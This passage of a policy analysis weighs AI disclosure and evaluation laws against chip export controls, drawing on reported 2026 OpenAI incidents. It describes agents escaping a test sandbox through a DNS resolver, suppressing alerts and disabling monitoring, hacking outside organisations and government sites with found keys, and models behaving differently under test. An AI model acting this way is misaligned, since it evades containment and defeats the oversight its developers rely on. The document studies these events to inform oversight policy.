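The second complaint is stronger because the promise was more precise. In its May framework, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges at least three violations,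 and three would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating, "Critical", for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately, but that would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in each model report, as the law firm O'Melveny notes.

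Anyone with the framework and the model reports could spot the missing tiers, so SB 53 made OpenAI easier to check. But it also gave developers a reason to promise less, which is a good argument for the federal minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act.

Outsiders have a harder time judging whether a disclosure is true or complete. By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, an independent research group, then found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either incident when the news broke. If Transluce is right, OpenAI's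 public list of incidents was incomplete, and outsiders needed technical skill to notice.

### Who reads them

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made the most use of OpenAI's disclosures. His office began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and soon subpoenaed OpenAI, while continuing to monitor compliance across the industry (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it misled the public and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. He wants a court to make it change its practices.

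In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta's case draws partly on OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's report that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Boone describes a public-nuisance claim, and Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither source mentions SB 53, so California's most important action against a frontier developer seems to rest mainly on laws much older than the technology. A violation of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices generally. Nobody appears to have paid a fine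 under SB 53.

The suit could also discourage companies from disclosing problems. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A rival that had not disclosed similar incidents would have given Bonta less to quote. A reporting duty would reduce that advantage by making silence illegal. Congress could also limit the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it. US aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who confidentially report their own mistakes, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

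Other officials have had less success. They had read enough to ask good questions but could not compel answers. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Members of Congress asked the company for key records "to little avail", Mission Local reported.

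### Whether conduct changes

The best example of a company acting on a published promise involves a voluntary document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, outside experts cited the framework to argue that OpenAI might already have crossed its own line (Fortune (2026)). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had rated the unreleased Astra as Critical and had paused some development for two weeks (Fortune (2026)).

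OpenAI followed its framework, but that does not prove the framework caused the pause. Thousands of its agents had just broken out of a test environment and hundreds had attacked another company, which would have been reason enough to stop. The public also learned of the pause only after it had ended.

#### The September pause

The second pause is a better test of what a reporting law would add, because its dates are clearer. On 20 September, OpenAI was testing an agent on an information-search task. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had announced tighter security for such tests only a month earlier.

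OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September and said it had stopped running its most capable models. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so the company apparently found the problem on the day it happened. The deadlines below assume that it did.

| Rule | Would it have covered the escape? | Report due | Who would have received it |
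|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | 5 October | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Perhaps, if it counted as loss of control | 23 September | Commerce Department |
| None: OpenAI's own decision | – | Published 25 September | Everyone |

So federal officials would have heard at most two days earlier than they did. The public would have learned less from a confidential report to Commerce than from OpenAI's own account.

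A reporting duty might have mattered more for the other incidents OpenAI disclosed alongside the escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the same Friday it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to collect Department of Education data, all of it public. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI warned the agencies weeks or months later. Only OpenAI knows when it first learned of the incidents, and Commerce could have demanded that date under a 72-hour rule.

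Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the pause itself or to let an outsider check that it was safe to restart. OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and retesting the system, and then judged for itself that it had met those conditions. Even the framework it wrote for SB 53 may not have applied, because the model was still in training and the framework covers released models and, only "in some cases", models used internally. A law passed by Congress would have to cover training explicitly to apply to such incidents.

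OpenAI changed its practices that autumn. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing this kind of training. No law required any of this. Fear of another escape and public embarrassment over the first ones probably influenced OpenAI more than SB 53 did.

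### What outside evaluators could see

Outside evaluators could establish whether a company's account is true, which published documents alone can't do. Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders work inside their companies in late 2026.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks that include AI speeding up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
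| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
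| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the broadest access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it can no longer veto METR's reports. One METR evaluation has reached people who might act on it. The November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development soon led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

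In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". The programme the company announced on 16 November is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

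The terms of publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reserves the company's right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unflattering. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer admitted that a team had skipped a test, the admission would therefore be of limited use. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still publish the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

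Apollo Research calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and it soon had reason to use that right. In early December Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

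It is too early to say who is right about the scope. Apollo can complain in public, but if OpenAI doesn't give way, Apollo can only finish a smaller study or leave. A statute could change this, because a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act could insist on its legal right of access.

### What a test can establish

Even with full access, an evaluator can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network once has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Somebody may also later build tools that let it succeed.

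Evaluations can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without sabotaging any. If the true rate of sabotage were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.003. The evaluators therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model completing a million tasks a day would sabotage about 3,000 of them. More testing lowers the highest rate that evaluators cannot rule out, but never to zero. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

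Evaluators should therefore report what they tried and how much effort they put in. A law that requires only a pass-or-fail result will yield less information than they have.

### Objections and replies

Critics say disclosure laws produce paperwork, and OpenAI's two frameworks are a good example. The company told Fortune that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks, while the framework it wrote for regulators explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI seems to have written the second document to satisfy the law while still managing severe risks under the first. But SB 53 makes the framework written for regulators binding, so California can require OpenAI to follow it or pay a penalty.

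Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent loss-of-control incidents. An evaluator who tried to break out of the test environment might have found the DNS gap, but an annual check on whether a company followed its framework probably would not have.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets SB 53 the more modest aim of producing evidence for later policy. The law has produced some, but it may have missed the year's most informative incident. The report says California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

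#### Cost

The direct costs look small for the companies with the most duties. Apollo's six people worked for four months, or two person-years, which would cost $1 million at $500,000 per person per year, including overheads. The smallest company that the FRONTIER Act counts as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If it paid for 20 outside evaluators and 50 compliance staff all year at the same rate, the cost would be $35 million, or about 1% of that spending.

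The smallest company that counts as large spends about $333 million a year. Ten compliance staff and a $2 million audit would cost it $7 million, or about 2% of that. These are rough guesses, and if compliance actually cost five times as much, the company would have a reasonable complaint. Delay could cost more than staff, but publishing a report doesn't stop a company from training or selling a model. OpenAI's two voluntary pauses probably cost it far more than complying with SB 53 did.

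#### Secrets and capture

xAI has sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). That is a different law from SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets and doesn't require them to publish their datasets. Evaluators inside the company are a more serious worry, since METR now works at two direct competitors. OpenAI's protocols call for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which is a sensible way to handle the risk.

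A tougher law could also protect the firms that ask for it. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may well have mixed motives, but SB 53's revenue threshold means the law's heavier duties apply to OpenAI and its richest rivals long before they apply to a start-up.

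Companies could more easily capture the evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. An evaluator that could earn the most by selling itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest, even if it behaves well. Congress could bar companies from buying an evaluator for some years after it assesses them.

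#### Whether the government can judge what it receives

Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 to establish CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That would pay for 40 staff at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Britain's equivalent has had about £66 million a year. CAISI would struggle to test every frontier model thoroughly even if its budget has since doubled.

Reading what companies send would take fewer people. Suppose ten large developers each file four summaries of internal risk, five model reports and one audit a year, and six of them also have two outside evaluations each, for a total of 112 documents. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, five people could nearly keep up. Incident reports would add an unpredictable amount of work, since OpenAI alone disclosed dozens of incidents in 2026. Testing whether the documents are true would cost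 the most, because the government would need engineers, computing power and access to the models.

Hiring those engineers may be harder than paying for them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. Before Congress gives Commerce new reports to read, it could ask CAISI how many of its staff could test a developer's containment today, and base the budget on the answer.

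## Comparing what each policy does about AI risks

A transparency and evaluation law mainly addresses dangers from American AI models, while chip controls mainly address dangers from Chinese ones. Which policy should come first therefore depends partly on which country's models seem more dangerous. It also depends on how much difference each policy would make, and there is less evidence on that than advocates of either policy tend to admit.

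| Threat | Better chip enforcement | Transparency and evaluation law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer loses control of a model | Almost no effect | Applies directly | Strong that it happens, thin that disclosure prevents it |
| Someone misuses a US model | Almost no effect | Applies directly | Documented attacks, little on what a law would change |
| Someone misuses a Chinese open-weight model | Delays newer models | Almost no effect | Forecasts by insiders |
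| The Chinese military uses AI | Raises the cost | Only through reports of stolen models | Mostly classified |
| The US loses its lead | Applies directly | Could slow US developers slightly | Forecasts by insiders, benchmark scores |

### Dangers from American models

American developers have already lost control of models. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during testing. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents without disclosing them. Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to check it, and wants public, standardised tests.

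A transparency and evaluation law would apply to these companies directly, but a developer can report an accident promptly and still have another one, as OpenAI did in September. The law would prevent accidents only if somebody could make the developer change what it does.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from the first week of December that would give the government more of that power. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced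 model. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would displace stronger state laws.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it is signed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed it in mid-2027, its evaluators would probably start work around the end of 2028. OpenAI had two serious escapes within three months in 2026, so several more serious incidents could happen before then.

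The evaluators' independence is another weak point. CAISI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If CAISI had the power to stop a company's model, a president could use it to favour one developer over another. Private evaluation has a different problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick. Congress could require both government and private evaluation, which would cost more but make it harder for a company or the White House to hide a bad result.

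Chip controls do almost nothing to reduce the risk that American developers lose control of their AI systems, because those developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. Some supporters hope the controls will help indirectly, by widening the US lead over China so that American companies hurry less. That is possible, but OpenAI paused twice in 2026 even though Chinese competitors were only months behind, and American companies also race one another.

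In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Export controls could not have stopped them because Claude was running on Anthropic's own computing power. Anthropic could monitor the accounts and close them, and an outside evaluator can test how well a company detects and stops such misuse. Developers already have commercial reasons to catch hackers, so a transparency and evaluation law would help most at companies that make less effort to do so.

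Chip controls matter slightly more if someone steals a model's weights, since the thief needs computing power to run the model. But a hacking group could do a lot with a few hundred chips, and no plausible enforcement would stop that small a number from reaching China.

### Dangers from Chinese models

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model, remove its safeguards with further training, and run it on their own or rented chips, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. An American law has little power over developers in China, and even less over people who already have a copy.

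Without a new law, the government can at least test these models and warn people about them. In a 2025 test of models that are now old, CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

Chip controls can't recall a published model either, but they might delay the next one. Suppose an American model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw in January, and a Chinese open-weight model can do the same in June. Software companies have five months to use the American model to find and fix those flaws before criminals can look for them with the Chinese one, whose use nobody supervises. If chip controls added three months, the extra time would be valuable, especially to hospitals and water companies that update their systems slowly, but the delay would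 achieve little if nobody used it to fix flaws.

Military use is the most common reason for the controls and the hardest to assess. In a June statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren said China was working "feverishly" on AI, including weapons systems that it could turn against the United States. Nvidia has said the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call. Both could be true, because an army can use a contractor's chips or rent chips from a company that bought them for another purpose.

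Even strict enforcement of export controls would probably leave China's military plenty of chips for running models that analyse satellite images or plan supply routes. If the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right and enforcement had stopped 90% of them, 66,000 would still have reached China. The controls are more likely to hold back the military indirectly, by slowing the civilian companies whose models it might use. A transparency law would do even less to hold back the military, though an incident report might reveal that someone had stolen an American model's weights.

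Losing the American lead matters mainly because it could make the other dangers worse. If Chinese developers had the best models, American companies could not study a new ability before it appeared in a model they didn't control. American companies would also be less willing to delay a release for safety testing. McGuire considers keeping the lead critical and chip flows crucial to it. The argument depends on whether a lack of computing power is what holds Chinese developers back.

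### How far chips hold Chinese developers back

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The strongest recent evidence that chip controls limit Chinese developers comes from the weeks after the November 2026 rule on remote access. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

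An hour on a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, cost about $7.19 in late November, according to a price index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, $150 million would buy about 21 million hours. A B300 does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100, so this equals about 52 million H100-hours, or three-quarters of what it takes to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, so Moonshot may have lost more computing power than this.

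If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with its plans cited by The Business Times. Doubling the gap would raise the average age of Moonshot's best model from three months to six. That would add only about three months to its average lag behind the frontier, provided each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as before. The forecast is a worst case, since the rule still allows licensed access and small data centres.

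Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' sources say the chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Z.AI has an obvious interest in saying this, but if the claim is true, the company has made up for some of its chip shortage with better engineering.

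These forecasts come from unnamed people, but there is firmer evidence of which chips Chinese developers use. A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training it, and the numbers depend partly on the hardware. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue looked for traces of these numbers in published weights, then searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released since April 2026 matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper, the older Nvidia generation that includes the H100.

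DePue confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The method identifies the hardware that created a model's starting values, so the models were probably, though not certainly, trained on Blackwell chips too. It doesn't reveal where the chips were, since a smuggled chip in Shanghai would presumably leave the same traces as one lawfully rented in Malaysia. The study is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but much better evidence that leading Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's newest chips in 2026.

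The small gap between Chinese and American models is the best argument against the controls. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Epoch AI compared benchmark scores and found that Chinese models lagged by an average of about seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk. Still, four years of controls have not produced the large and growing American lead that many supporters expected.

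Supporters reply that the controls leaked so badly that they have never really been tested, and both the smuggling estimates and DePue's findings support this. But the reply also makes the case for controls hard to disprove, because supporters can blame any disappointing result on poor enforcement. The November rule should allow a fairer test. If Chinese developers have lost most of their rented chips by the end of 2027 and are still only three to six months behind, it will be hard to argue that chips are the main constraint.

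### What 100,000 chips could train

The calculation below shows what a quantity of diverted chips could do. It assumes that one developer has 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The result is three times the 10²⁶ threshold that California's law and the FRONTIER Act use to define a frontier model. Less than a sixth of the central estimate of smuggled computing power would therefore be enough to train a model that meets that definition.

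That doesn't mean a Chinese developer has done it. Smugglers deliver chips in lots to many buyers, so one developer may never have had 100,000 of them connected in one place. The developer would also need electricity, data and skilled engineers, and would want spare chips for experiments and serving customers. Passing the threshold would not by itself make the model as good as the best American ones. But a model can be useful without coming near the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a twenty-fifth of that computing power.

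The result depends heavily on how many chips the developer can connect. In the same 90 days, 10,000 chips would perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and they would need more than nine months to reach the threshold. With 760 chips, roughly the number above which the November rule requires a licence for Chinese customers, it would take over ten years. The rule could therefore do a lot of good without ending remote access, as long as it keeps Chinese companies from renting large connected clusters.

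A similar estimate suggests that perfect enforcement from the beginning would have put China about seven months behind where it is now. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, the total was about 2 million and would have been about 1.3 million without them. If China's computing power doubles every year, it had 1.3 million about seven months earlier. Stopping half the smuggling would have gained about three months, and stopping 100,000 chips less than one.

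Those figures overstate the policy's effect. Better enforcement in 2027 would not remove the chips already in China, and if developers use a delay in getting chips to make their training more efficient, the delay in AI will be shorter. If China's computing power doubles every six months instead of every year, all the delays are half as long. Including the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may have rented abroad would raise the maximum delay to about 14 months, but the November rule already restricts those rentals, so the extra delay would not be due to Congress.

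### Distillation

Chinese developers can also gain from American computing power without using the chips themselves, through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing power that made the answers good.

Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International. Suppose a developer obtained that many answers, each 2,000 tokens long, and used them to train a model with a trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the training would take:

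6 × 10¹² × (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

About 760 H100s could do that in three months, so a Chinese company could do it in a rented data centre small enough to need no licence. Most large Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would further reduce the computing power needed. But developers need a capable model to start from, and building one takes far more chips, so distillation can't entirely remove the need for large numbers of chips.

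American officials and AI researchers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. When US officials accused Moonshot of using it for Kimi K3, researchers pointed out that nobody had published proof and that the model had technical innovations of its own, Shen (2026) reported in July in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. By late October there was a more specific allegation, that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek model had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). That allegation concerns newer models, so it doesn't settle the argument about K3.

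DeepSeek's researchers seem to think distillation matters a great deal. They estimated that losing all access to it could increase their lag from between three and six months to nine months. By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, at least as much time as overseas chips save Moonshot, if the release schedule is a good guide. The two effects might not simply add together, and both figures are guesses. But DeepSeek's estimate was internal, so the company had an incentive to be honest, which makes its guess more credible than a public statement would be.

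Neither policy before Congress would do much about distillation. The exchanges with American models take place on American companies' own computers, so chip controls don't apply, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic are already blocking suspicious accounts, and The Business Times' sources say these safeguards partly explain Z.AI's delay. Congress could add large distillation campaigns to the list of reportable incidents, which would cost little and help officials judge whether chips or American models' answers are contributing more to Chinese progress.

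### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Industry groups argue that tighter controls would give foreign competitors AI supremacy, Roll Call reports. Buyers who turn to Huawei give it money and experience that help it improve its chips, so the controls might cause only a short delay and eventually make Huawei a stronger competitor.

The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers has some merit, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Nvidia could sell the H200 to China under licence for much of the year, but in September it was still saying that the licences had generated little interest. Beijing also issued import permits case by case, which is odd for a government that badly wants foreign chips. It may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers even while American chips were on sale, so lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily keep China dependent on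 Nvidia.

Chinese developers seem less willing than their government to wait for domestic chips. DePue's results suggest that four of them were using Blackwell chips in 2026, although they could have used Chinese chips without legal risk. Huawei's chips were evidently not yet good or plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's.

The main disagreement is about timing. Suppose, using invented dates, that China would make all the advanced chips it needs by 2035 without controls and by 2033 with them. The controls would hold China back until 2033 and help it for the next two years. On those dates, someone who expects AI to become dangerously capable before 2030 should favor the controls, and someone who expects that in 2034 should not. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real dates, but with AI advancing as quickly as it did in 2026, the years just ahead probably deserve more weight than the mid-2030s.

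### Enforcement first

Supporters of putting enforcement first include McGuire and, in Congress, Warren and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Schumer said in September that President Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call. Warren wants Congress to set export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and Beijing in which technology executives take part.

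Their argument depends on further enforcement having a large effect on Chinese AI. It was probably stronger before the November rule, which tackled the biggest source of computing power. Congress would now mostly be targeting the remaining sources, including smuggling and chip sales to Chinese affiliates in the United States. On the estimates above, success against smuggling might be worth a few months. That is useful, but less than talk of a race implies, and it wouldn't have prevented any of the accidents at American developers.

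A better argument for enforcement is that the November rule has to be enforced to work. The rule relies heavily on companies to check their customers, and McGuire says the hearings illustrated the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". If companies do these checks badly, Chinese developers could get back much of the computing power they just lost. The gain from enforcement would then be closer to 14 months than seven.

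### Transparency first

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. He says catastrophic risk is urgent because the most advanced AI is becoming harder to control. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that 81% of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, and the figure doesn't show whether voters would prioritize a reporting law over chip enforcement.

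An advantage of this position is that the danger has already appeared, in companies that American law can reach. Its weakness is that disclosure may not lead to safer conduct. The main evidence that it does is how one company behaved in 2026, under public pressure and without much help from the law. The SAFE AI Act would depend less on disclosure changing conduct, since officials could set standards and block a release. But it would take longer to start and do more damage if officials used it badly.

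A law that only requires reporting would therefore bring a small but fairly reliable gain in knowledge. The stronger bills would improve safety more, but that improvement depends on competent and independent officials. The urgency Steinhauser describes is a better reason to start the reporting duties now than to wait until Congress agrees on everything else.

### Both together

Dario Amodei makes the most developed argument for combining the policies. In his plan, chip controls would provide extra time, and regulation would ensure that it is used to make AI safer. Newsweek reports that he would also crack down on distillation and rapidly improve laboratories' security, to slow China enough that democracies can "pace the frontier" through regulation.

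If regulation slowed American developers to three-quarters of their present speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the United States would lose roughly three months of its lead every year. A lead of three to six months would last one to two years, and a lead of nine months would last three. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because slowing American developers would slow them too.

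The argument is sound, but it applies only to regulation that slows AI development. A law that only requires disclosure would hardly do that, since compliance might cost a large developer 1% or 2% of its AI spending. So Congress doesn't need to fix the chip controls before passing one. But the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of AI abilities could delay American companies by months, and a lawmaker who worries about China could reasonably want to see the November rule working first.

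Amodei's plan also depends on three measures against China all succeeding. If laboratories' security failed and someone stole the weights of a leading US model, most of the American lead would disappear at once, regardless of how well the chip controls had worked. Incident reports on stolen weights are therefore more useful to the plan than they first appear.

### A pause instead

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, is calling for a pause and a chip ban. She compares AI to nuclear power and has proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. A pause would address loss of control more directly than disclosure could, because developers would not train the models that might escape.

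The effect of a pause in AI development depends on what China does. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers didn't, an American lead of three to six months would last about that long, or perhaps somewhat longer because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil. Amodei says he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but he thinks that is unlikely. Nuala O'Connor, the technology-governance specialist, doubts that the federal government has a clear legal mechanism to impose a pause across the industry. Congress could create one, and the SAFE AI Act would partly do so.

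Supporters of a global pause have reason to care about chip enforcement even if they dislike export controls, because better records and location checks would make a pause easier to verify. Governments would have to know where the large clusters of chips are and whether anyone is using them for training. Nobody can currently say how many of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are in China.

### Neither

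In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why lawmakers are panicking when they could use existing laws. They also suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are spending money very quickly, may want a slowdown for financial reasons rather than for safety. The companies may well have such motives, but their models did hack outside organisations.

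The argument for relying on existing laws has better support, because neither the November rule nor California's suit against OpenAI needed a new statute. Officials can make real progress on both policies if they want to.

But existing laws work only when officials know what happened, and California's case relies partly on reports that OpenAI chose to publish.

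## Fitting both into the congressional calendar

Different committees handle export controls and AI rules, so Congress could start on both in January. The two would later compete for Senate floor time, space in the defense bill, the president's signature and the capacity of the Commerce Department, which would probably have to carry out both.

### Who handles what

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
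|---|---|---|
| Export controls and BIS | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Duties on AI developers | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| CAISI and technical standards | Commerce | Science |
| Money for BIS and CAISI | Appropriations | Appropriations |
| Defense bill | Armed Services | Armed Services |

An inquiry into chip smuggling would take little time from the people writing an AI law. Elizabeth Warren is in line to chair Senate Banking, and Maria Cantwell to chair Senate Commerce. Each would have her own staff and hearing days, so Warren's investigators could match chip serial numbers while Cantwell's lawyers draft a bill. A few members would have to divide their time. Andy Kim, for example, has sat on both committees.

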